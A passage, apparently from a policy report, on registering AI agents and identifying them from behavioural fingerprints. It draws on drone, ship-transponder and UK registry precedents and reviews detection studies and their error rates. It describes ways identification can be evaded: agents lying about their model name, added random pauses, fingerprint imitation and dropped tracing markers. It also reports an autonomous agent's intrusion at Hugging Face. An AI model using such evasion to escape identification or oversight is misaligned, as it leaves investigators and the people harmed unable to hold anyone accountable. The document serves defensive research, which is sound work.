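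Remote ID spread more slowly. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by the FAA-funded university group ASSURE, reports FAA figures from April 2025, 13 months after full enforcement began. Owners had listed Remote ID equipment for 50% of commercial registrations and 30.5% of recreational ones. Actual compliance may be higher, because some owners never update their entries and others fly only at sites where the equipment isn't required. Of the commercial registrations with Remote ID, 81% were for drones that had it built in, and the rest were for drones that needed a separate module. Most of these owners therefore didn't have to add anything to comply, which is a good argument for building registration into the software that people use to create agents.

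Hobbyists don't have to register a drone that weighs less than 0.55 pounds (250 grams), and DJI, the dominant manufacturer, sells several popular models just under that weight. Such drones made up 32% of those that ASSURE's researchers detected and could sort by weight. If a registry exempted agents with a spending limit below €100, deployers would probably set many agents' limits at €99. A deployer could also divide one agent's budget among ten copies, which is much easier than making a drone lighter.

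Enforcement has concentrated on dangerous flying. In February 2026 the FAA (2026) announced fines for 18 operations with violations between 2023 and 2025, ranging from $1,771 to $36,770. The largest was for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. The FAA also suspended or revoked eight pilots' licences in 2025. The trade publication DroneXL (2026) reports that every operator who was fined lacked a commercial licence and had failed to register the drone, although the FAA's announcement doesn't mention this. Even if true, this doesn't prove that unregistered pilots are more dangerous, because the FAA can punish licensed pilots by suspending their licences and may therefore fine mainly people without licences.

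The FAA became stricter with drone operators in 2026. Its new policy requires legal action when a flight endangers the public or enters restricted airspace, with fines of up to $75,000 per violation. The agency also started a programme that offers eligible first-time offenders a lower penalty if they admit liability and give up their right to appeal. Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026) reports that the authorities seized more than 500 drones between the start of the football World Cup and 2 July. These seizures enforced restrictions on flights near matches, not registration rules. A regulator of agents could copy the lower penalty for first-time offenders, which would suit deployers who forgot to register.

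The police were slow to use the system. In 2024 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the local forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how it could help an investigation, and that the FAA had no timetable for giving them access to registration details. By 2026 the GAO considered the FAA better placed to provide that access, but was still not satisfied with the Department of Homeland Security's response on a separate app. A hotel manager is even less likely than a police officer to look up an agent's identifier, unless the hotel's booking software does it for her.

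Identification also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The sensors in the ASSURE study could detect only drones that were broadcasting their identity, yet more than a fifth of the flights they detected went above the general limit of 400 feet. Some of those pilots may have had permission. ASSURE's follow-up project, *Analyze Drone Traffic*, also reported a significant share of flights above the FAA's local altitude limits.

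Drone registration is most comparable to agent registration for honest and careless owners, who respond to convenience in much the same way whatever they are registering. It is least comparable for enforcement. About half the flights in the ASSURE study stayed within roughly 600 feet of the operator, so a police officer who sees a drone can often walk over to its pilot, but an agent's deployer may be in another country. A drone owner also has to buy each additional drone, whereas a deployer can start thousands of agent instances before an official begins reviewing the first application.

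### Ship transponders

International rules require large ships on international voyages, and all passenger ships, to carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed. Crews have a selfish reason to comply, because the signal helps other ships avoid hitting theirs. The captain may switch the transponder off if broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example from pirates.

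Crews also switch off their transponders to hide illegal fishing or cargoes that break sanctions. In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (2022), Heather Welch and colleagues identified more than 55,000 suspected cases of fishing vessels deliberately doing this between 2017 and 2019. These gaps hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity. The figure leaves out vessels that never used a transponder.

In 2020 the US State Department, Treasury and Coast Guard listed disabling ships' transponders among the signs of sanctions evasion, and urged insurers, banks and port authorities to look out for it. Shipowners need insurance and access to ports, so they can't ignore all of these organisations for long. Many commercial agents similarly depend on payments, so payment providers could check whether they are registered.

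The comparison fails once the signal stops. Satellites or radar may still find a ship that goes silent, and its track has a gap that an analyst can measure. If the booking agent stopped signing its requests and came back through an ordinary browser, the hotel would see just another visitor, with no gap to measure. Someone would have to recognise the agent from its behaviour. The agent would also face no risk comparable to the increased chance of collision when a ship's crew switches off its transponder.

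### The UK's records of government algorithms

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a common format in which British public bodies publish how and why they use algorithmic tools, including tools that help staff assess eligibility for benefits. The government introduced it in 2021, and its use was voluntary for more than two years. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) announced a new public repository and repeated a recent government commitment to require departments to use the standard.

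The requirement greatly increased the number of published records. By May 2025 the repository held 59, and officials had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The government then listed the relevant tools in its departments as of March 2025 and promised to publish a record of each by the end of the year. It met the deadline, and the total later reached 125.

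The list probably helped as much as the requirement, because officials could see which records were missing. But the list covers only the tools that departments identified. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance only encourages the wider public sector to publish records. It also allows exemptions, such as where publication might harm law enforcement or help people cheat the system. The number of records also doesn't show whether they are useful. In March 2026 officials studied how far the records improve public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*.

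This experience applies best to agents inside a large organisation. A ministry has a known address, a chain of command and no wish to hide from its own government. A company's directors could also tell every department to list its agents by a certain date. Nobody can send that instruction to an anonymous deployer. The repository also describes tools that officials introduce over months, so its managers have never had to deal with copies of an agent that appear and vanish in seconds.

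### How much a partial register would cover

None of these schemes reached everyone, and an agent registry won't either. Even if most agents are registered, most of the harm can come from the unregistered ones. Suppose that 90 out of 100 agents are registered and each of those 90 causes one incident a year, while the ten unregistered agents cause ten each. The registered agents then account for 90 of the 190 incidents, or about 47%.

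In general, if *c* is the share of agents that are registered and each unregistered agent causes *k* times as many incidents as a registered one, registered agents account for this share of incidents:

*c* / (*c* + *k*(1 − *c*))

If unregistered agents caused incidents at ten times the rate of registered ones, a registry would have to cover about 97.6% of agents before registered agents accounted for 80% of incidents. The figure of ten is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real ratio. If most harm came from ordinary accidents and the two rates were equal, a registry with 90% of agents would cover 90% of incidents.

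The result also depends on whether people count by deployer or by running instance. Suppose one of the ten unregistered agents starts a thousand copies of itself, while every other agent runs as a single instance. Registered agents would still make up 90% of agents by deployer, but only about 8% of running instances. A regulator who published only the first figure would give a very misleading impression.

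A registry that covers 47% of incidents is still worth having. In 90 of the 190 cases, the hotel could find someone to call within minutes. If a fault appeared in Model M, the registry's staff could warn the deployers of every registered agent that used it and so prevent some incidents. Investigators could rule out registered agents whose logs showed no matching activity and focus on the rest. Registered agents would also provide labelled examples of how known models and harnesses behave, which analysts need to identify undeclared agents.

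## Recognising an agent from what it does

An airline can use recordings of the booking agent's earlier signed visits to help recognise it without a signature. The airline's programmers look for habits that set the agent apart, such as how long it pauses before a click, and store them as a fingerprint.

### Making a fingerprint

The work has five steps:

1. Collect labelled activity, meaning visits by agents that the airline can already name. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this with a short script on each web page, which timed every action to the millisecond.
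2. Turn each visit into a list of numbers, called features. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 41, including the time before the first action, the average pause between actions, the depth of scrolling and the share of clicks that landed on links. For a coding agent, the features might cover which tools it chose and whether it ran tests after its last edit. For an agent that writes text, they might cover its wording.
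3. Train a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of features go with which agent. Some of the recordings stay out of the training so that the airline can use them as a test.
4. Store the result, either as the trained classifier or as a separate profile for each agent.
5. Compare each new visit with the stored result. The program reports the closest match, or "unknown" if nothing is close enough.

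Separate profiles are easier to share and extend. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, used them to recognise models by their writing. Their program counts how often each sequence of two to five characters appears in a text and gives more weight to rare sequences. The average over everything the agent wrote is its fingerprint, *f*. Each known model has a template, *t*, which is the average fingerprint of its recorded runs. The program subtracts the average of all the recorded runs, *μ*, to remove what the models have in common, and picks the model with the largest value of

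cos(*f* − *μ*, *t* − *μ*)

This value, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the agent overuses and underuses the same sequences as the model in the same proportions, and about 0 if their patterns of use are unrelated. To add a new model, an analyst records a few runs and averages them, without retraining anything.

Several studies report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. Suppose a classifier attributes 80 visits to Model M and is right about 60 of them, while Model M actually made 100 visits. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. The F1 score is

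2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here is about 67%. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the models, with each model counting equally however many visits it made. A high macro F1 can still hide one model that the classifier nearly always gets wrong.

### Watching an agent or testing it

Passive methods use only what an agent does during its normal work, while active methods send it test questions or tasks and study the responses. LLMmap, which Pasquini and two colleagues published in 2025, is an early active method. It sends eight questions to an application and identifies the model from the answers. According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, it was right more than 95% of the time across 42 model versions.

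The airline can't use LLMmap on the booking agent, because the agent arrives to buy a ticket and doesn't answer questions. The airline can passively observe the agent, as it can every visitor. Active methods are more useful to someone who is allowed to give the agent tasks, such as an auditor checking whether the agent runs the model named in its registry entry.

Pasquini and colleagues also describe a harder situation, which they call blind, where a company under attack sees only the requests and commands that reach its own computers, not the agent's messages or tool calls. Their method is passive in that nobody questions the agent, but they design the system the agent visits, so they can get the agent to do something revealing.

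### Telling agents from people, and one product from another

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents on a website built for the study, with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Five of the agents were commercial products (OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the agent in its Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Manus), and two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 students made 546 in total for comparison.

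The researchers first tried to identify visitors from browser properties such as fonts, screen size and number of processor cores, which gave a macro F1 of about 80%. The main difficulty was that Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser properties when they ran on the same Mac. Using typing, scrolling and mouse movements instead raised the score to 99.9%. With both kinds of evidence, the researchers classified every test visit correctly.

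Some of the agents' behaviours were easy to see. Their pointers jumped straight to their targets, whereas people moved the mouse continuously across the page. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern inserted most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters.

These near-perfect scores come from tasks that the classifier had been trained on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 63% and 80%. Adding the browser properties raised it to between 93% and 97%. The classifier also had labels for only seven agents, so it could not correctly identify an eighth. The human visitors were all students at one university. An airline would need to test its classifier on a much wider group, including people who navigate by keyboard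 or with a screen reader.

The team also turned on both controls for AI bots in the free version of Cloudflare's protection, but didn't test its paid products. Only Manus was unable to complete the tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, but the researchers had trained it on hundreds of visits by each of them.

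Websites can also use evidence from the network connection. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it first sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and different software sends different lists. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined these lists with the timing of requests, their headers and behaviour on the page. On the study's own test site, a simple classifier separated six agents from each other, from people and from traditional web crawlers with 100% accuracy. Claude's and Gemini's agents had almost identical network traffic but could be distinguished by how they used the mouse and keyboard.

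Network evidence is available sooner than behavioural evidence. Kang and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 score above 60% after three requests. FP-Agent needed about a minute of activity to approach its best score when it used both browser properties and behaviour, and about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. An airline could often wait that long before accepting a payment, but a website where an agent reads one page could not.

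### Finding the model inside a browser agent

Some products let customers choose the model, so knowing the product doesn't always reveal the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to identify the model directly. They ran 14 models in the same harness, Midscene.js, and gave each one 1,050 tasks, either answering questions from Wikipedia or shopping on Amazon. They assumed the visitor was already known to be an agent, so their test included no people.

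The headline result of 96% is the F1 score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The macro F1 over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks, and the lowest score for any model was 45%. The macro scores are far above the roughly 7% expected from guessing, but an analyst would still make many mistakes.

Timing was the most useful clue. Models differ in how long they take to act and in how much their pauses vary. The classifier needed a fairly long visit to measure these differences. Its macro F1 averaged 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, compared with 75% for complete visits.

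Identifying a model also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the classifier's macro F1 was about 97% when it had to choose between two models and 78% when it had to choose among all 14. It would probably do worse with a database of hundreds of models, unless the analyst could first narrow the list.

The most serious limitation for a shared database is that the fingerprints depend on where and how the researchers collected them:

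| What changed between training and test | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73–79% |
| The task, on the same website | 41–56% |
| The website | 26–30% |
| The harness (six models, so guessing gives 17%) | 10–21% |

The classifier scored 97% at recognising one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on a set of Wikipedia questions when it had trained on similar ones. It scored below 2% after training on a different set of Wikipedia questions.

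When the classifier was trained on recordings from both harnesses, its score recovered to between 74% and 81%, and mixing tasks from one website worked similarly well. So the airline could build a good classifier for its own pages, but a hotel couldn't just copy the airline's profile of Model M. The hotel would have to make its own recordings or contribute some to a common collection. Fingerprints of whole products look easier to share, since the FP-Agent classifier worked well on a new task once it could use browser properties, but it wasn't tested on another website in that study.

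### Checking the model inside a coding agent

Many companies reach models through an intermediary, which could secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one they paid for. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, an active method for detecting this in coding agents. The tester runs the harness on a computer they control, so they can see every file the agent opens and every command it runs, but the model runs on someone else's server.

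LIDAR uses three small programming jobs, each in two versions:

- The agent fixes a bug. In the second version, the instructions also tell it to run the tests before it finishes.
- The agent runs some tests and then fixes a bug. In the second version, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and the tester sees whether the agent tries again immediately or looks for the cause.
- The agent changes a function to match a written description. In the second version, one of the existing tests contradicts the description.

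Different models may write the same correct program in different ways. In one example, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and reported that it had finished. Kimi K2.7 opened the file again to check the edit, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. LIDAR summarises six runs in 272 features and compares them with earlier runs by known models. It gives less weight to differences that also occur when the same model repeats a job.

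The researchers tested 24 models in three harnesses, with separate reference recordings for each harness. LIDAR identified the right model 91% of the time in OpenCode, 99% in OpenHands and 96% in mini-swe-agent. The last result is especially encouraging because they chose all of LIDAR's settings using the other two harnesses. The 24 models included close relatives, such as GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the method can identify a version as well as a family. LLMmap identified the right model only 45% to 57% of the time in the same harnesses. Its questions work best when the answers come straight from the model, and a harness adds instructions and tools that change those answers.

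LIDAR was less reliable when the true model might be missing from its references. The researchers used recordings of 16 models as references and tested LIDAR on those models and four unseen ones. It named the known models correctly in 71% to 76% of cases. When it failed to do so, it usually rejected the model as unknown and otherwise gave it the wrong name. It mistook an unseen model for a known one in 12% to 15% of cases.

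An auditor could use LIDAR to check the model field of a coding agent's registry entry without access to the model developer's logs. The auditor would need to know which harness the agent uses and have recordings from it. The method also assumes that the agent uses one model throughout, so it wouldn't work properly on an agent that plans with an expensive model and edits with a cheap one. The researchers have not tested it against a service that deliberately imitates another model's behaviour.

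### Identifying attackers in a decoy system

The company under attack has no such control over the harness, so Pasquini and colleagues built decoys, fake services that exist only to attract intruders. One appears to hold passwords for electricity substations. To get them, the attacking agent has to state which model it uses and write several short documents, such as an entry for an operator's log. They called the decoys shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which people's pronunciation of the word revealed where they came from.

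The researchers ran 15 models in popular harnesses and gave them seven kinds of attack to carry out. On the two decoys that collected both names and writing, they identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. The names the agents gave were enough to identify the model in 88% to 90% of runs, while the writing alone identified it in only 36% to 54%, depending on the decoy and on whether the task or harness was new.

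Many agents first identified themselves as older models that are no longer available. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models before its own. The researchers therefore listed common false names and accepted the first plausible name that wasn't on the list.

A simple instruction defeats this rule. When six models were told to claim to be a particular other model, the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. Their writing still identified the right model in 77% of these runs, compared with 81% without the instruction, which shows that an agent can lie about its name without changing its style. This smaller test used one kind of attack and models whose writing was already in the database, so its scores aren't comparable with the 36% to 54% above.

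Another decoy identifies the harness. Its log contains three passwords or access codes in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of these before the model can read them, each in its own way. If an agent later tries to log in with a shortened one, the way it was shortened points to the harness. The decoy also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds, because harnesses give up after different lengths of time. It also checks whether the agent sends several requests at once or one after another. Rules based on these signs identified the harness correctly in 92% of runs across four harnesses. The researchers wrote the rules before the test by reading the harnesses' code. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test can't fully separate the effects of that harness from those of that model.

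These decoys suit a security company that studies attackers, but they are less useful to an ordinary hotel, which can't ask every customer's agent to write an operator's log.

### What a match identifies

The methods give answers at different levels:

| Method | Person or software | Product | Harness | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP-Agent | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a product | No |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Assumes software | No | No, but needs recordings from it | Yes, including size or version |
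| LIDAR | Assumes software | No | No, the tester must know it | Yes, including version |
| Shibboleth traps | Assumes software | No | Yes, with a special decoy | Yes, including version |

None of them identifies the person or company responsible. If the airline's classifier reports Atlas, the agent could belong to anyone who uses that browser. If it reports Model M in Example Travel's harness, there are far fewer candidates, but the deployer could be Example Travel or the hotel chain that licensed the booking agent. The airline could search the registry for every deployer that has declared that combination and ask each one to check its logs.

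### A record for the signature database

A fingerprint that reliably identifies an agent on the airline's website in October could lead a hotel to misidentify it in December. Anyone who uses a stored fingerprint therefore needs to know how the contributor made it. Here is an example record for the booking agent, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | FP-0093, version 1 |
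| What it recognises | Model M (release of 9 September 2026) in harness 4.2; does not identify the deployer |
| Profile | Average and normal variation of 41 features, in feature format 2; link to the original recordings |
| Conditions of collection | 14–16 October 2026; 600 flight bookings on Example Air's website; ordinary instructions; no added delays |
| Source of the label | Signed requests from the agent, and the model and harness in registry entry EX-0417 |
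| Shortest usable visit | 100 events |
| Missed visits | 24 of 200 further visits by this agent |
| False matches with known agents | 30 of 2,000 visits |
| False matches with unfamiliar agents | 52 of 400 visits, by four agents left out of the training |
| False matches with people | 10 of 5,000 visits |
| Contributor | Example Air's security team; an outside tester repeated the test on 20 October |
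| Expiry date | 15 November 2026, or any earlier change to the model, harness or standing instructions |

The record needs several error rates because a single accuracy figure would hide important differences. In this example, the fingerprint rarely matches a person but matches 13% of visits by unfamiliar agents, a rate similar to LIDAR's. An airline that only wants to offer agents a separate booking page might accept that. An investigator who wants to accuse a particular company shouldn't. (How much a match proves also depends on how common the agent is among all visitors, and on whether someone is imitating it.)

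The source of the label matters because an error in the label carries over into every later match. If Example Travel had switched models without updating its registry entry, the airline would have stored the new model's behaviour under the old model's name. Signed requests wouldn't reveal the mistake. An active test like LIDAR could provide a second check if it were adapted to booking agents.

A record stays useful for longer if it includes the original recordings, because analysts who later discover a better feature can recalculate the profile from them. They couldn't do that from 41 averages. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria published all their data and code, and Lugoloobi and colleagues released their labelled recordings, so a database could start with both collections.

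The feature format needs its own version number. Security staff already exchange short codes called JA3 fingerprints, which summarise the list of encryption methods and other details that a program sends when it opens a connection. Kang and colleagues explain that Chrome began to send part of this information in random order, so the same browser could produce many different codes. A later format, JA4+, solved this by sorting the list first. A database that mixed the two formats without labelling them would miss genuine matches.

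### When to renew a record

Changing an agent's harness requires new recordings, and changing its standing instructions can too. In a test with four models, Lugoloobi and colleagues told the agents to shop by a fixed procedure, such as looking at results in the order displayed. The existing classifier's macro F1 fell from 92% to 44%, then rose to 96% after retraining on recordings of agents that followed the procedure. Random pauses between actions also reduced the original classifier's performance, and retraining recovered most of the loss.

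An out-of-date database can produce false matches as well as missed ones, because the program may identify a new model as an older one that it has on record. LIDAR did this with 12% to 15% of samples from unseen models. LLMmap did so with at least 90% in the same test, though it had no training examples of unfamiliar models.

New models also arrive quickly. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 14 models for a paper first released in May 2026, and only one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, is among the 24 in the current version of the LIDAR paper, from November. This is partly because one team needed models that could read screenshots and the other needed models that could program. But all the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the later study are newer releases.

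Sometimes a model changes while its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which a dated version of GPT-4o evaluated the work of other agents. In May 2026, its evaluations strongly influenced the agents' preferences in all eight runs. In June, the researchers repeated the experiment with the same named version and measured zero influence in all eight runs. They concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. This single case didn't involve fingerprints, but it shows why a record can't rely on the version name alone.

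There is little direct evidence about how long a fingerprint lasts if nobody announces a change. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria saw no substantial drift in most commercial agents during their study, but ChatGPT Agent's browser properties changed, probably because of updates. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from the pattern of their one-token answers (a token is a word or part of one), found that reference recordings need refreshing when a model changes. It measured stability only over a short period, not several months.

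Retraining is quick, but collecting new recordings takes longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained their classifier on all 14 models in about three seconds, but collecting the recordings had taken about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the models they reached through paid services. LIDAR needs 90 runs for a full set of references for one model in one harness, although 54 runs gave 94% accuracy instead of 95%.

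Given these costs, a sensible rule would be to renew a record after every known change to the model, harness or instructions, and to check it monthly regardless. For a small monthly check, the airline could record 50 new visits by the booking agent and see whether the fingerprint still recognised about as many as before. The monthly interval is a guess based on the GPT-4o case and the pace of new releases, and the database's managers should adjust it once they have their own figures. Decoys need renewal too, because attackers can learn to avoid them once someone publishes a description.

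For registered agents, the registry can trigger the renewal. When Example Travel reports on 10 November that it has replaced Model M, the database can mark FP-0093 as out of date the same day, without waiting for 15 November. When an undeclared agent changes, nobody will report it, so the analyst has to look for indirect signs, such as a sudden rise in visits that the program labels "unknown", and then collect new recordings.

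The database should keep expired records and mark them clearly, just as the registry keeps old versions of an entry for investigators.

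## Deciding what a match proves

When an airline's program reports that a visit matches an agent's stored fingerprint, someone has to decide whether to act on the match. That person needs to know the program's error rates and how rare the agent is among the airline's visitors. If the agent is rare enough, most matches will come from other visitors, even if the program's error rates are low.

### Ten sessions in ten thousand

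Suppose a website has 10,000 sessions in a day, and the agent that investigators are looking for made 10 of them. A detector catches 96% of the agent's sessions and wrongly flags 1% of all the others. (These figures are invented, and this 96% is a catch rate, not an F1 score.)

| | Sessions | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sought agent | 10 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |
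| Total | 10,000 | 109.5 | 9,890.5 |

Only 9.6 of the 109.5 matches, or about 9%, are correct. A match is still useful evidence, because it raises the chance that a session is the agent's from 0.1% to about 9%. But an official who blocked every match would block about ten of other users' sessions for each one of the agent's.

In general, let *π* be the agent's share of all sessions, *s* the share of its sessions that the detector catches, and *q* the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags. The share of matches that are right is

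*sπ* / (*sπ* + *q*(1 − *π*))

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies this formula, called the positive predictive value, to systems that screen many innocent people. People often confuse the result with *s*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but even physicians have put the figure at 80%.

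The same detector's flags can therefore be mostly right in one setting and mostly wrong in another. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 1% of the essays, about 16% of the flags are right, compared with 95% if AI wrote half of them.

When the agent being sought is rare, a low false-match rate matters more than a high catch rate. *StepShield* (2026) compared detectors of rogue agents on a test set in which 8.1% of the cases were rogue. One detector caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the non-rogue ones, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. Another caught 86% but wrongly flagged 78% of the non-rogue cases, so only about 9% of its alerts were correct.

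A company buying a detector should ask the seller for *s* and *q* separately, because the share of correct flags in the seller's own test can be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were correct, but 87% of the test runs were failures. According to the paper, most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

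Investigators rarely know *π*, and they can't easily estimate it by counting matches. The website would average about 100 matches on days with no visits from the agent and 109.5 on days with ten. Chance could produce a difference that small, and so could a slight error in the detector's stated false-match rate. A true rate of 1.1% instead of 1% would add ten false matches.

### A second test

Now suppose the website checks the 109.5 matches with a second detector of the same strength, whose errors are independent of the first one's. It confirms about 9.2 of the 9.6 true matches but only about 1 of the 99.9 false ones. About 90% of the sessions that match both times are the agent's, but the website now misses about 0.8 of the agent's ten sessions instead of 0.4.

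Checking two sessions with one detector doesn't have this effect. Suppose a customer uses an unfamiliar agent that pauses before each click for about as long as the agent being sought. If the detector flags it on Monday, it will probably flag it again on Tuesday for the same reason. If the detector repeated half of its mistakes, the second check would leave about 9.2 true matches and 50 false ones, so about 16% would be right. If it repeated all of them, the second match would add no evidence.

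The same caution applies to repeated runs within a single test. Wang and colleagues count LIDAR's six runs of a coding agent as one sample, "not six independent identity decisions".

A better second test uses a different kind of evidence, such as the agent's writing if the first test used its timing. The two tests may still share a weakness, as when a slow internet connection changes both the pauses on a page and the timing of network requests. The database's managers can measure the overlap by running the second test on sessions that the first one wrongly flagged. If it flags much more than 1% of them, the 90% figure is too high.

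Investigators can also narrow the search before they use the detector, which can help as much as a second detector would. If payment records show that all ten of the agent's sessions are among 100 that used the same card, running the detector once on those 100 gives an expected 9.6 true matches and 0.9 false ones, so about 91% of the matches are right.

### Other reasons for a wrong match

The calculation so far assumes one false-match rate for all visitors, but real rates differ between groups. The example record FP-0093 correctly matches 88% of the booking agent's visits. It wrongly matches 0.2% of visits by people, 1.5% by other agents in the database and 13% by unfamiliar agents. Suppose 10,000 visits consist of 9,000 by people, 900 by known agents, 90 by unfamiliar agents and 10 by the booking agent. The program produces 8.8 true matches and about 43 false ones. Unfamiliar agents make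 less than 1% of the visits but cause more than a quarter of the false matches. If a popular new product raised their visits to 900, they would cause 117 false matches.

A stricter threshold reduces this problem, but fewer known models are then identified. In one test of LIDAR, Wang and colleagues cut the share of unseen models mistaken for known ones to 2.5%, but LIDAR then correctly named only about 59% of the known models. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether their program could recognise that a browser agent's model was missing from its training data. They left out one model at a time and scored the program on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored above 0.6 for most models, but high accuracy on known models does not guarantee that it will recognise new ones as new. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the program had trained on it, yet when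 it was left out, the program scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets of tasks.

New models turn up in practice. In a small trial of their decoys on real attackers, Pasquini and colleagues found a model and a harness they had not tested. An analyst should suspect that a model is missing from the database when matches suddenly increase after a new release, or when many visits only just pass the threshold and a second model fits almost as well.

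A correct match may also leave too many possible deployers. A registry search for Model M might return 400 companies and miss an unknown number that never registered. Narrowing the search to Model M in a popular harness may still return dozens. The official should not assume that the best-known company on the list made the visit, even though it may have the most traffic.

Outdated fingerprints also cause wrong matches, and even a small change to an agent can make matching less reliable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* describes a detector that compares an agent's runs with trusted earlier ones. When the researchers made the agent's choices more random, the detector's score on the same 0.5-to-1 scale fell from 0.818 to 0.793. New reference runs raised it to 0.814. If the airline's monthly check shows that FP-0093 now matches 60% of the booking agent's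 signed visits instead of 88%, the airline should stop using that fingerprint to identify unsigned visits.

Laboratory tests also leave out much of what happens on a real website. Lugoloobi and colleagues included no people or other bots, and they did not vary the servers' hardware or location. They did run three models with two different serving programs. A classifier trained on one program and tested on the other had a macro F1 of 83% to 84%, compared with 94% to 97% after training on both. A fingerprint from one hosting company may therefore work less well when another company hosts the same model.

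An ordinary program can behave exactly like an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, calls such a program a "behavioural twin". The study's agent and its twin ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, but to different remote services. Rules based only on behaviour could only flag both or miss both. The practical remedy is to check a random sample of real-world matches by other means, such as asking the customers whether they used an agent.

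Finally, a match can result from deliberate imitation. The GhostPrint work, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that a provider can tune a weaker model to copy another model's fingerprint.

### From "this looks like Model M" to "Company C is responsible"

Even a correct match identifies software. To hold a company responsible, an investigator has to establish several further facts, each with its own evidence.

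| Claim | Why it might be false | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The session resembles Model M | Someone used an expired fingerprint or misread the score | The saved session, the fingerprint's version and its error rates |
| Model M controlled the session | False match, missing model or imitation | A second independent test, or the model provider's logs |
| A particular account made the calls to Model M | Many accounts were using the model at that moment | Provider logs that contain the same content at the same time |
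| Company C controls that account | Stolen password, or an account that a reseller shares among customers | Account records, such as contracts, payments and login history |
| Company C's agent took the harmful action | The account was also running other agents | A signed request for that action, and the company's own log |
| Company C should answer for it | An attacker misled the agent, or a customer gave the instruction | The agent's instructions and permissions, and what the company knew |

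Doubts about the individual claims add up. If the first claim is certain and each of the other five is 90% likely to be true given those before it, the final conclusion is only 59% likely.

The third claim is hard to establish because the website records what the agent did and the model provider records its account, and neither can see the other's records. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to link these records. An authorised investigator puts distinctive content where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference number in a support message, and notes the time. The investigator then asks model providers to search their own logs for that content within a few moments of that time. Because the providers do the searching, the investigator doesn't see other customers' conversations.

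An exact reference number works when the operator is careless, but an agent that summarises pages may drop the number before the text reaches the model. For such agents, and for operators who try to remove the markers, the investigator can search for a combination of features of meaning or style that the agent needs for its task. This search returns a ranked list of candidate sessions, so it can produce false matches. It also requires providers to be honest and keep logs. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose operators run the model on their own computers.

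The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how little behaviour may reveal about the responsible company. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* says Hugging Face didn't yet know which model it was or whether someone else hosted it. A fingerprint database would have been of limited help. OpenAI's technical report says the model behind most of the activity was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so outsiders had no recordings of it.

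Credentials provided the link instead. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face about credentials that OpenAI's agents had found. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. The credentials belonged to Hugging Face users who had nothing to do with the attack, so an investigator who relied only on the account records would have blamed those users.

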